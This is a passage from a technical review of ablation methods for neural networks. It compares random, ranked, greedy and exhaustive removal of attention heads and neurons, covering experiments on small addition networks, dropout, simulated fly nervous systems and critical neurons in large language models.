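Whether a mask search finds the copies can depend on where it starts. Suppose performance varies smoothly as 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃), where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the mask settings for the three copies. The gradient for the first copy is (1 − m₂)(1 − m₃). In the intact model every setting is 1, so this gradient is zero and the search cannot move. With every setting at 0.5, the gradient is 0.25 for each copy and zero for the other 141 heads, so the search picks out all three copies. Averaging gradients along the path from 0 to 1, as Senthil Kumar does for edges, gives each copy a score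 of one third. Trained networks may not behave this smoothly between on and off. Senthil Kumar also warns that backup name mover heads may rank low in an intact model, and Senthil Kumar's condensed circuit omits three of the eight in GPT-2.

| Procedure | Cost of choosing 3 of 144 heads | Result on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablations | 144 evaluations | Every head scores zero |
| Weight norm | None | Unrelated to whether heads are copies |
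| Gradient attribution | One forward and one backward pass, or several if averaged | Zero at the intact model; one third per copy if averaged |
| Greedy removal | 429 evaluations | Ties until two copies are gone |
| Mask ascent | One forward and one backward pass per step | No movement from the intact model; finds all three from 0.5 |
| Enumeration of triples | 487,344 evaluations | Finds the destroying triple |

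An experimenter can also start with a large destroying set and shrink it. Hadad and colleagues find small circuits in the same way, starting with the full model and dropping each component in turn if the rest stays faithful. To shrink a destroying set, the experimenter starts with all 144 heads removed, restores them one at a time, and keeps each head restored only if the behaviour still fails. In the example with three copies, this ends after 144 evaluations with only the three copies removed. If restoring a component never breaks a working behaviour (the monotonicity condition), restoring any one component in the final set brings the behaviour back. The set may still not be the smallest possible. For example, if the behaviour needs both head A and at least one of the three copies, removing A is enough to destroy it, but a search that restores A first ends with the three copies removed.

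Under monotonicity, hitting sets can make this search exact. Hadad and colleagues use small blocking sets to put a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Similarly, an experimenter can collect groups of components that are each sufficient for the behaviour, then remove the smallest set that includes at least one component from every group. If the behaviour survives, the remaining network contains another sufficient group, which the experimenter shrinks and adds to the list before trying again. If the behaviour fails, no smaller set could have destroyed it. This takes 433 evaluations for the copies, but it is infeasible for the quorum because there are far too many sufficient groups of 72 heads to list.

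### What a search can prove

If ablating a set of components destroys the behaviour on fresh prompts, the behaviour is fragile to the loss of that many components, however the experimenter found the set. If a search finds no such set, one may still exist. More computation makes the search less likely to miss it but cannot rule out a miss.

A search of this kind failed in one of Oskin's tests on the GPT-2-style model. Oskin took the shortest list of top contributors that supplied 90% of the net support for the predicted token, and removed more and more of them, starting from the top. For 14 of 39 predictions, none of these removals changed the token. Removing the top 128 components in the same model changed nearly every prediction, so the failed search does not show that those 14 predictions were robust.

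Only enumeration or a proof puts a limit on the worst case. If an experimenter tests all 497,784 sets of one, two or three heads in GPT-2 small and none destroys the behaviour, the worst-case tolerance is at least three for those prompts and replacement values. Senthil Kumar runs exhaustive tests on circuits of up to 13 edges, which have at most 8,192 subsets. Proofs can cover infinitely many inputs, but they take much longer than tests. Hadad and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on average to find a provably robust circuit in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and about 50 minutes for a network that classifies small colour photographs. Choosing circuits by testing sampled inputs took a fraction of a second, but only 19% of those circuits in the digit network and 47% in the photograph network stayed within tolerance over the whole region of inputs. The adversary in that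 comparison varies the inputs, not the removed components. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification software is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

### When removing more restores the prediction

Searches often save time by assuming that once removing some number of components breaks a behaviour, removing more keeps it broken. Oskin tested this assumption in a search for the smallest k at which removing the top k contributors to a prediction changes the predicted token. Trying every k in turn is slow. Bisection uses the assumption to test the middle of the range, discard half, and repeat, so a list of 53 components takes about six tests.

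In all four models, some predictions changed when Oskin removed a certain number of components and then changed back when more were gone.

| Model | Predictions that changed at some k | Of these, restored by a larger removal | Bisection exact | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's GPT-2-style model | 25 of 39 | 28% | 84% | 4 components |
| The same design with sigmoid neurons | 37 of 38 | 11% | 100% | 0 |
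| GPT-2 | 31 of 33 | 16% | 94% | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 of 32 | 17% | 90% | 25 |

The percentages come from only 25 to 37 predictions per model, so the differences between models may be due to chance. Bisection can overestimate how many components must be removed to change the token, because removing more components sometimes restores it. For example, removing the top five components might change the token, removing six to nine might restore it, and removing ten or more might change it again. If bisection tests eight, the token is unchanged, so the search moves upward and returns ten instead of five.

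Oskin attributes the reversals to self-repair. Components share sources, so removing one more changes what many of the others compute. In the GPT-2-style model, the score of the predicted token fell by only 42% to 50% of the total contribution removed, because the remaining components made up the rest. Scanning every k avoids the bisection error but tries only one set at each size, so it still gives only an upper bound, which is how Oskin describes the result.

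Testing sufficiency by keeping a set and replacing everything else gave more erratic results. Oskin traced each prediction back through the components that supplied its top contributors, then kept larger or smaller parts of this graph. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping a median of 154, 282, 588 and 1,724 components preserved 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% of predictions, respectively. If a set really produced the prediction, adding components to it should not make it do worse. But even the largest of these sets is about 1% of the model, so the test replaces nearly the whole model, and the kept components receive activations far from any the model normally produces. How far depends on which set is kept, whether or not it is the right circuit. Removing a small set from an intact model disturbs it much less. The backward search that starts with every head removed has the same problem, so its result is only a proposal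 until it is retested by removing only that set from the intact model.

### Fair comparison with random removal

Noise alone can make the worst of many removals look damaging. Suppose accuracy is 90% on 400 prompts, so each score has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the worst of 144 equally harmless removals would score about 4 points too low on average, and the worst of 487,344 about 7 points too low. Scores on the same prompts share some of their error, so the actual gap is usually smaller. An experimenter can remove this bias by choosing the set on one group of prompts and measuring the damage on another. Senthil Kumar uses 2,000 examples to rank edges, 2,000 to choose between circuits and 1,000 held out until the end. On the held-out examples, 91 of 96 circuits still met the accuracy requirement they had met during selection.

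The test also has to include enough predictions. On 28 predictions, Oskin's traced graph preserved 54% and an equally large set of top contributors preserved 32%. On 150 predictions, the order reversed. The graph preserved 60% and the top contributors preserved 65%.

Random sets should match the chosen set in size and in the number of components from each layer, because a search may simply have picked a sensitive layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this when it ablates the 128, 256 or 512 attention heads that score highest on a measure of how sharply peaked their attention is. These heads cluster in late layers, so the control removes as many other heads from each layer as the main ablation does. At 512, some layers had too few other heads, so the control there used the lowest-scoring heads even where they overlapped with the chosen ones. The random sets in *Which Attention Heads are like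 the Human Head?* (2026) match the chosen sets in size but not in the number of heads from each layer.

Output size also matters, because removing a component with a large output disturbs the whole model. Oskin divided the drop in the predicted token's score by the average change in the scores of all other tokens. Removing the 64 components that contributed most to the token gave a ratio of 5.5, while removing the 64 with the largest activations gave 2.7. To control for output size, an experimenter can group each layer's components by output norm and draw the random set from the same groups as the chosen set.

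Many studies draw their random sets only from components outside the chosen set. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes the 20 highest-ranked components and uses a single fixed random seed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) draws five new sets of heads at every k, all outside the chosen sets. This control shows whether the chosen components matter more than the others, but the random curve measures how well a behaviour withstands random loss, so its draws must be able to include any component. In the chain, random sets of 14 that exclude the three necessary heads leave the behaviour intact every time, while unrestricted sets break it 27% of the time.

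When the spread across random draws is about as large as the mean, readers also need the median, the 5th percentile and the worst draw. For example, in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8%. Removing five chosen heads lowered it by 40.6%. Five draws have a 23% chance of including at least one of the most damaging 5% of sets, while 59 draws have a 95% chance. The sets also have to be drawn separately for each k, the number of components removed. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* shuffles all the heads five times and removes them in each shuffled order, so if a shuffle starts with an important head, the score stays low at every later k.

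The random baseline should include as many attempts as the search. If a greedy search evaluates 1,925 sets, the experimenter can evaluate 1,925 matched random sets, keep the most damaging one, and measure its damage on fresh prompts. If the greedy search finds a set that is no more damaging than this one, its ranking of components did not help.

### Summarising the curves

To compare networks, experimenters usually reduce each curve to a number. Let Q(k) be performance after k removals, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and chance scores 0. The area under the curve for n components is the average height of the line through these points:

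A = (1/n) × Σ [Q(k) + Q(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 0 to n − 1.

The number of removals to half performance is the smallest k at which Q(k) is below 0.5. On the adversarial curve, this number is one more than the worst-case tolerance for a threshold of 0.5.

| | Chain | Copies | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Area, adversarial | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.50 |
| Removals to half, random | 30 | 115 | 73 |
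| Removals to half, adversarial | 1 | 3 | 73 |

The adversarial areas of the chain and the copies are both close to zero, because the average runs over 144 removals and the curves differ only in the first three. Over the first 14 removals, the areas are 0.04 for the chain and 0.18 for the copies. The number of removals to half performance shows the difference directly, but it ignores the rest of the curve. If a search stops before performance falls below half, the experimenter can report only that the number for that search is greater than the largest k tried.

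## Experiments on small networks trained under controlled conditions

Two trained networks can have different removal curves because they use different algorithms, or because one spreads the same algorithm over more components. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to change how concentrated a circuit is while keeping its algorithm the same. Sager and colleagues do this with small networks that add numbers. They alter the training procedure, check that the networks still add in the same way, and then compare the effects of removing neurons in several different orders.

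### Addition modulo 31

The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 30 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 31, so 20 and 15 give 4. Of the 961 possible pairs, 60% are for training and 40% for testing. The network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and one output for each of the 31 possible answers. It fits the training pairs after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data), but its test accuracy stays near zero for more than a thousand epochs before it rises abruptly. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

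The networks that generalize use a Fourier algorithm, which treats each number as a position on a clock face with 31 hours. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/31. The first layer represents both inputs by their angles at several frequencies, and hidden neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle. The score for a candidate answer c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/31) over the frequencies. The right answer gets the highest score because all of its cosines equal 1, while the cosines for any other answer partly cancel.

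### Equalizing credit across neurons

Ordinary training leaves about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average size. Sager and colleagues trace this to differences in the learning signal that each neuron receives. For neuron j, that signal is the gradient gⱼ of the loss with respect to the neuron's incoming weights, and they call its length ‖gⱼ‖ the neuron's credit. Their intervention, credit equalization, moves each neuron's credit towards the layer's average ḡ:

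new gⱼ = (gⱼ/‖gⱼ‖) × [(1 − β)‖gⱼ‖ + βḡ]

At β = 0, training is unchanged. At β = 1, every neuron with a nonzero gradient receives the same credit, without changing the direction of its gradient. For example, if a layer's only two neurons have credits of 3 and 1, the credits become 2.5 and 1.5 at β = 0.5, and both become 2 at β = 1.

Credit matters here because of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. The optimizer, Adam, adds this pull to the gradient and then rescales the total to a roughly standard step size. The weights of a neuron with little credit still change by full-sized steps, but most of each step shrinks them. When Sager and colleagues left the gradients alone and rescaled only each neuron's decay, the circuit spread out as much as it did under credit equalization. When they rescaled the gradient and the decay by the same factor, the circuit stayed concentrated.

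Full equalization raised the effective neuron count (256 times the participation ratio of the outgoing weight norms) from about 154 to 254, while test accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.976. The norms make the equalized circuit look more even than it is. Sager and colleagues also removed each neuron in turn and computed the participation ratio from the effect on the correct answer's score. Over eight seeds (training runs with different random starting points), equalization raised this ratio from 0.42 to 0.80, or from about 108 to 205 effective neurons.

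There is good evidence that both networks use the same algorithm, though not in exactly the same way. A Fourier-type formula fitted to either network's scores on the training pairs classifies every test pair correctly. It explains 57% of the variation in the ordinary network's scores and 42% in the equalized one's. The equalized network also uses more frequencies. When only the strongest eight of the 15 input frequencies were kept, accuracy was 0.97 in the ordinary network but 0.86 in the equalized one. Any difference in robustness between the two may therefore come partly from the number of frequencies, not only the number of neurons.

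### Random, ranked and greedy removal

Sager and colleagues removed neurons from the first hidden layer by setting their outgoing weights to zero, then tested each network without retraining it. For random removal, they drew 20 sets of neurons at each of eight sizes, from 10% to 80% of the layer. For norm-ranked removal, they removed the neurons with the largest outgoing weights first. They scored both methods by average accuracy between 0% and 80% removal (the area under the curve). They also ran a greedy search, which they stopped when test accuracy fell below 0.5.

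| Removal from the first hidden layer (means over three seeds) | Ordinary training | Full equalization |
|---|---|---|
| Random: average accuracy | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Norm-ranked: average accuracy | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Greedy: neurons removed before accuracy falls below 0.5 | 23 | 61 |

The distributed circuit did better under all three procedures, even though it started from a slightly lower accuracy. In a larger run with ten seeds, the ordinary network scored 0.672 under random ablation and the equalized one 0.773, a difference far larger than the standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.014 between seeds. The norm-ranked results were just as consistent, with the ordinary network scoring between 0.29 and 0.34 across the paper's separate runs and the equalized one between 0.57 and 0.60. Greedy ablation required 43 removals at the intermediate setting β = 0.25 and 59 at β = 0.5.

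Random removal makes both networks look more robust than they are. If average accuracy never rises as more neurons are removed, the random scores mean that the ordinary network's accuracy is still at least 0.59 after it loses 51 random neurons. Removing 23 chosen neurons, or 9% of the layer, brings it below 0.5. The equalized network keeps an accuracy of at least 0.67 after losing 77 random neurons, but falls below 0.5 after losing 61 chosen ones. Neither network has a single bottleneck, but both are less robust than the quorum. An adversary might need fewer neurons than the greedy search did. However, the search chose neurons using the same test pairs that measured the damage, so the damage may be slightly overstated.

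In the equalized network, average accuracy was 0.581 when neurons were removed in order of outgoing norm and 0.770 when they were removed at random. This gap is surprising because the norms are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of only about 9% of their mean. If norms measured importance, the two kinds of removal would have nearly the same effect. One possible explanation is that the neurons with slightly larger norms tend to share a frequency, so removing them together damages that frequency badly.

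Removing whole frequencies also does more damage when the strongest are targeted than when they are chosen at random. Sager and colleagues deleted four of the 15 frequencies from the first layer's weights, over five seeds with 20 random draws per network. In the ordinary network, accuracy was 0.44 after deleting the strongest four and 0.83 after deleting a random four. In the equalized network, it was 0.73 and 0.87, respectively.

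### Removing the least useful neurons first

Removing neurons in the opposite order reverses the ranking. When Sager and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, the ordinary network kept its accuracy above 0.9 until it had lost 62% of the layer, compared with 20% for the equalized network. They also tried a greedy method that removed, at each step, the neuron whose removal raised the training error least. This method could remove 191 neurons from the ordinary network and 160 from the equalized one before test accuracy fell below 0.9, with standard deviations of 4 and 18 over five seeds.

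This order approximates a third curve, the highest performance possible after k removals, which measures how much of the network is unnecessary for the task. In the invented model with 144 heads, someone who chooses the least harmful removals can take out 141 heads from the chain, 143 from the copies and 72 from the quorum. An adversary needs to remove 1, 3 and 73 heads respectively to break them, so the quorum is the hardest to break even though it has the fewest unnecessary heads.

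The same contrast appears within a single type of trained network. After ordinary training, a layer can lose 191 well-chosen neurons and still score above 0.9, but it falls below 0.5 when it loses 23 others. The nearly unused neurons don't take over when working ones are removed, so they don't protect the layer against an adversary. They do make it look more robust under random ablation, because about a third of random removals hit a neuron that contributes almost nothing.

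The nearly unused neurons give the network room for further learning. When Sager and colleagues retrained the addition networks to subtract, the ordinary network took 640 epochs on average to reach an accuracy of 0.9, and the equalized one took 1,540. In a separate run, they deleted the nearly unused neurons before retraining. This left accuracy on addition unchanged but raised the ordinary network's retraining time from 652 epochs to 1,204. An ablation test allows no retraining, so this spare capacity cannot help the network withstand one.

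The least-damage order also measures something different from how even the weights are. A network trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, had a participation ratio of 0.93 without any equalization, compared with 0.59 for the network trained with Adam. Greedy pruning could still reduce the AdamW network to 77 neurons at an accuracy of 0.95, close to the 70 it kept in the Adam network.

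### Is equal credit responsible for the tolerance?

Credit equalization changes the course of training, so the tolerance might come from a side effect. Sager and colleagues tested this by leaving the gradients unchanged and rescaling the outgoing weights to a fixed pattern after every update. When the pattern had a participation ratio of 0.99, average accuracy under random removal was 0.777, the same as with credit equalization in that run. Greedy removal took 68.7 neurons with the constraint and 66.7 with equalization, with standard deviations of about 11 over five seeds. Evenly sized outgoing weights are therefore enough to reproduce the tolerance without credit equalization.

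Making the incoming weights equal in size left the participation ratio at 0.66, and the network withstood both random and norm-ranked removal slightly worse than the ordinary network did.

The link between even weights and tolerance holds best for networks with the same design. Adding batch normalization, which puts each neuron's input on a standard scale, gave a participation ratio of 0.81 and an average accuracy of 0.805 under random removal. The equalized network without it had a higher ratio, 0.99, but a lower accuracy, 0.776. The participation ratio therefore cannot replace a removal test when two networks differ in design.

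The results extend to some other small tasks. On a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, equalization raised the random score from 0.485 to 0.633 and the norm-ranked score from 0.149 to 0.468 over ten seeds. In a small transformer with an unusually wide MLP block, the norm-ranked score rose from 0.580 to 0.941. Sager and colleagues also trained a language model with 30 million parameters on simple stories. Balancing each neuron's weight decay against its gradient cut the share of nearly unused MLP neurons from 24% to 1.3%, and the random score rose from 0.422 to 0.489. They report only random removal for that model.

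In the main experiment, the adversary could remove neurons from only one layer of a network with 961 possible inputs. An adversary who could also remove neurons from the second hidden layer might need fewer removals. Larger models also have many more places where a bottleneck could form.

### Memorization in image classifiers

In an earlier paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues used random removal to study why some networks generalize and others memorize. They trained image classifiers on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can fit a shuffled label only by memorizing that image. They then set units to zero one after another in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images, averaging over ten random orders. The units were single neurons in a network for handwritten digits, and whole feature maps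 (the output of one filter across an image) in the last three layers of two larger networks.

The networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy faster, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster loss. Morcos and colleagues found a similar pattern in 200 networks they trained on correct labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The five that generalized best withstood random removal better than the five that generalized worst.

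They describe the networks that lost accuracy quickly as more reliant on single directions, meaning single units or combinations of units. The steep random curve suggests a slightly different description, in which many units are necessary. A network that relied on just one unit would have a nearly flat average curve, like the chain's at small k. This description fits their reasoning that memorization uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something the network needs.

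Morcos and colleagues also tested whether a unit's class selectivity predicts how much damage its removal does. Class selectivity measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of image than to the others. The correlation was only 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. An adversarial ablation that removed the most selective units first could therefore do less damage than a random one.

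*Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk, 2018) compared random ablation with a compression method as tests for memorization. The compression method takes a layer's activations for a group of images from the same class and rebuilds them from a small number of non-negative patterns. Both methods did more damage to networks that had memorized more, but compression separated the levels of memorization more clearly. Compression is not an adversarial removal test, because it alters all the units in a layer together.

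### Dropout and chosen loss

Dropout trains a network under random ablation by silencing a random fraction of its neurons at each step. Whether this also protects against adversarial ablation depends on how the network adapts. Morcos and colleagues argue that a memorizing network with enough capacity can copy information into several units, but that dropout encourages only enough copies to withstand the fraction of units removed in training.

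The experiment trained networks on handwritten digits, with either correct or shuffled labels and dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The networks lost little training accuracy until the fraction of units removed at random exceeded the dropout fraction used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels became much more sensitive to removal than those trained on correct labels. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust for all three dropout fractions.

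A network may need only a few copies of a behaviour to withstand dropout. If a behaviour has m copies and dropout silences each one independently with probability D, it silences all of them at once with probability Dᵐ. Keeping such failures to at most one training step in a thousand takes three copies at D = 0.1, six at D = 0.3 and ten at D = 0.5. Because dropout then rarely silences every copy, training puts little pressure on the network to add more. An adversary who knows where the copies are can destroy the behaviour with only three, six or ten removals, however large the network is.

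Networks may learn more efficient protection than copying. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat dropout as an erasure channel. Without error correction, the capacity left after N dropout layers is roughly C(1 − D)ᴺ, where C is the capacity without noise and D is the dropout fraction. With error correction it is roughly C(1 − D), because later layers can restore what earlier ones lost. For five layers with D = 0.2, roughly 33% of the original capacity remains without error correction and 80% with it.

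Marshall and Kirchner trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and measured how much information about the input reached each hidden layer. After training, the information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer, which they take as evidence that the network had learned error correction. When they increased dropout, more of the variation in each layer's activations lay along a few directions, as they would expect from a more redundant code, but they did not identify the code itself.

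Their evidence concerns random ablation and, as with Reed–Muller codes, does not bound the damage from adversarial ablation. The number of directions in which a layer's activity varies also does not show how many neurons carry the information. Suppose the activity of a layer of 100 neurons varies in ten directions. Ten neurons could carry all of the variation while the other 90 stay silent, or all 100 could share it, and the measurement would be the same. Removing the ten active neurons would erase everything in the first case, while removing ten neurons in the second would erase perhaps very little.

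Sager and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, though it is indirect. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 gave their addition network a participation ratio of 0.99 and an average accuracy of 0.82 under random removal. Credit equalization and the constraint on outgoing weights gave the same ratio, and the greedy search then needed almost three times as many removals to break the network as after ordinary training. Dropout may well bring a similar benefit, but they report only random removal for the dropout networks. On present evidence, training against random removal probably gives some protection against the removal of small chosen sets, but how much has not been measured. Running the same greedy search on the dropout networks would test this directly.

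### Harmless removals in a simulated fly

Searched and random removals can also do about equal damage. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,488 neurons in the nerve cord of a male fruit fly, using a connectome, a map of the connections between an animal's neurons. They protected 72 neurons that receive the stimulus or drive the muscles, then searched the other 2,416 for neurons that the simulation could do without. They measured damage as the average drop in how well the motor response matched that of the intact simulation.

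| Neurons removed | Damage, searched set | Damage, mean of six random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| 95 | 0.195 | 0.207 |
| 142 | 0.333 | 0.309 |
| 276 | 0.490 | 0.502 |

The search was designed to find harmless removals, so the table compares random removal with the least damaging order. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that damage in this model depends on how many neurons are removed and hardly at all on which ones. They attribute this mainly to a flaw in the model. The data did not indicate which neurons inhibit others, so every neuron in the simulation excites its neighbours, and activity saturates. When they added inhibition to the same circuit, removing 5% of the inhibitory neurons did 3.5 times as much damage as removing 5% of the excitatory ones.

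A weak search could produce the same table. The search had a budget of 400 evaluations, fewer than the number of neurons it could remove. An earlier version that removed at most three neurons at a time found only one that could be removed, and Mahdavi and colleagues recognised that this was a result of the budget. The searched sets also had an advantage that doesn't show in the averages. With 276 neurons removed, the searched set almost never failed the test of an adequate response, while random sets of only 218 failed it 21% of the time.

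The same search method was clearly effective, however, on a larger simulation, a model of the fly's whole central nervous system that has 176,422 neurons and includes inhibition. With a budget of 1,200 evaluations, Mahdavi and colleagues found 62,844 neurons whose removal caused damage of only 0.007. Removing random sets of that size caused damage of 0.727 on average, and the least harmful of 12 such sets caused 0.304. The search can therefore find structure when there is a lot of it, so a distributed function is the more likely explanation for the average damage in the nerve cord model, although the larger budget here prevents a firm conclusion.

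Neither explanation rules out a bottleneck in the nerve cord model. If one of the 2,416 neurons were indispensable, a search for harmless removals would leave it in place. A random set of 276 neurons has an 11% chance of including it, so there is a 48% chance that all six sets would miss it. A search for such a neuron would have to maximize damage instead.

Mahdavi and colleagues did find signs of bottlenecks in another simulation, a published model of fly walking with 4,604 neurons. The model's developers had reduced it to a circuit of 148 neurons: one stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three others, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. Removing any one of those three from the reduced circuit stopped the walking rhythm in all 32 test runs.

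A neuron that is indispensable in the reduced circuit may still have a backup in the full model. Replacing neuron 1167 with neuron 86, which the reduced circuit leaves out, lowered the damage from 0.912 to 0.078. The other two neurons, 277 and 617, look more like real bottlenecks. Removing them together did 0.89 less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, as we would expect if losing either one stops the rhythm. For pairs that included 1167, the difference was at most about 0.10, which suggests that losing 1167 alone does little harm while its backup is present.

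## Removing components from trained language models

Some early experiments on removing attention heads were meant to make language models smaller and faster. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in two trained transformers without retraining them. One model translated English into French and had 288 heads, 16 for each of three types of attention in each of six layers. The other, a version of BERT with 144 heads, judged whether one sentence follows from another.

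Removing attention heads one at a time had little effect. In the translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, only 8 of 96 removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations. No removal lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by more than 0.53 from its starting value of 36.05.

Michel and colleagues then cut each layer in turn down to its best single head. This had little effect in most layers, but in the last layer of the attention that links the French output to the English input, it lowered the model's score by 13.56 points. They kept whichever of the 16 heads gave the highest score, so removing any 15 heads from that layer must lower the score by at least this much. An adversary who removes 15 heads, 5% of the model's total, can therefore do at least the same damage.

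Michel and colleagues removed about 58 heads, or 20%, from the same model with no noticeable harm by starting with the heads that seemed least important. They scored each head by the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's on-or-off setting, and removed the lowest scorers first. BERT tolerated the removal of 40% of its heads in this order. Like the pruning of the addition networks, these results show that many heads are unnecessary, but the remaining heads may still include bottlenecks.

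Some heads became unnecessary during training. In a smaller translation model, quality after the first two epochs fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From epoch 10 onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its score. Michel and colleagues infer that the heads start out about equally important. An uninformative importance score could also produce the proportional drop, because it would amount to removing heads at random, and random removal has that effect whenever the heads' contributions are additive.

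### A few neurons that whole models depend on

An adversary has far more sets of neurons to choose from than sets of heads. Qin, Yu and colleagues searched 21 language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for small sets of neurons whose removal would destroy a model's performance (*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, 2025). They measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to each actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as one choosing evenly among ten tokens.

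Qin and colleagues ranked the neurons by their sensitivity to input noise. They ran each model on one 30-token passage, added random noise to the input 100 times, and measured how much each neuron's activation changed on average. They then zeroed the most sensitive neuron, the top two, the top three and so on until perplexity on the passage rose at least tenfold. This is targeted removal, although they call it a greedy search, because the order never changes after the initial ranking.

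Zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely damage each of the 21 models, and for 12 of them five or fewer were enough. The damage also appeared on text that was not used to choose the neurons. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, zeroing three neurons raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5 72B from about 10 to 22,400. The mildest case was Qwen2.5 32B, where zeroing 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101. After ablation, three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions.

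When Qin and colleagues instead zeroed up to 1,000 random neurons in those three large models, perplexity, averaged over ten draws, rose only gradually. Removing neurons ranked by the size of their activations or gradients also did only modest damage over the same range. An experimenter who used either ranking would have concluded that the models could lose 1,000 neurons, even though removing three chosen neurons was enough to destroy two of the models and removing seven was enough to destroy the third.

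The average can also hide individual random draws that badly damage the model. In Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing 1,000 random neurons in one part of the MLP blocks raised perplexity from 17.9 to an average of 113 over 100 draws, with a standard deviation of 191. If no draw improved the model, at least one must have raised perplexity to nearly 500.

### Why single removals miss the critical neurons

Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models.

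| Critical neurons zeroed | Llama 3.2 1B, highest perplexity | Llama 3.2 3B, highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Any three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

Ablating the four neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters much. A random draw would almost certainly not include all four. Even in a model with only 100,000 neurons, a random draw of 1,000 would include all four about once in 100 million draws.

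Qin and colleagues describe the critical neurons as a tightly coupled circuit in which each one depends on the others. Removing any one of them should then break the circuit, but any one of the four is enough to prevent a collapse, so they look more like redundant copies. Qin and colleagues also claim that the four are a minimal set, but their test shows only that removing fewer of these four doesn't destroy the model. Removing a different set of three or fewer neurons might destroy it.

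The four might not be true copies, because a threshold on the combined size of their activations could produce the same pattern. Tests on the seven critical neurons in Llama 3.3 70B are consistent with a threshold. Halving their activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but cutting them to 30% of their original size raised it to about 2,200, and zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing their signs, which preserves their size, raised it only to 26. The size of these activations may matter more than the information they carry, so replacing them with their means might do much less damage than zeroing them.

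The same few neurons support so many abilities that an adversary could break almost any behaviour in the model by removing them. This would reveal little about the circuit for that behaviour. An experimenter can check for this by measuring whether the same removal also breaks an unrelated behaviour.

### Attention neurons and the limits of the ranking

Most of the critical neurons were in the down-projection, the weight matrix that compresses an MLP block's result before the block adds it to the residual stream. They were also concentrated in the first and last layers. Qin and colleagues found no comparable collapse when they removed attention neurons instead. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-103. For random removal, it gives the mean and standard deviation over 100 draws.

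| Model | Intact | 1,000 random attention neurons | 1,000 top-ranked attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18.2 | 28.3 ± 14.8 | 109.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.9 | 28.2 ± 10.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.5 | 14.1 ± 0.2 | 14.8 |

Qin and colleagues suggest that down-projections are vulnerable because they compress information, so losing a few of their neurons removes information that the rest of the network needs. They did not test this explanation. The difference between down-projections and attention neurons may also come from the ranking, which is based on sensitivity to noise in the input rather than influence on the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the top-ranked attention neurons did less damage than removing random ones did on average, so the ranking was a poor guide to which attention neurons mattered in that model. A better search might still find a small set of attention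 neurons whose removal destroys the model's performance.

### One fragile layer among tolerant ones

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP block in most or all of its layers with many smaller blocks, called experts. In each layer, a router selects a few experts for every token and weights their outputs. OLMoE, an open model with 16 such layers, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer at a time, starting with the experts with the highest routing weights.

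They measured how much the loss rose, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The loss is the negative log probability of the actual next token, and the table gives the average rise over 500 token positions.

| Layer | One expert removed | Two experts removed | Seven experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Layer 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| Layer 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
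| Layer 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| Layer 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| Layer 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

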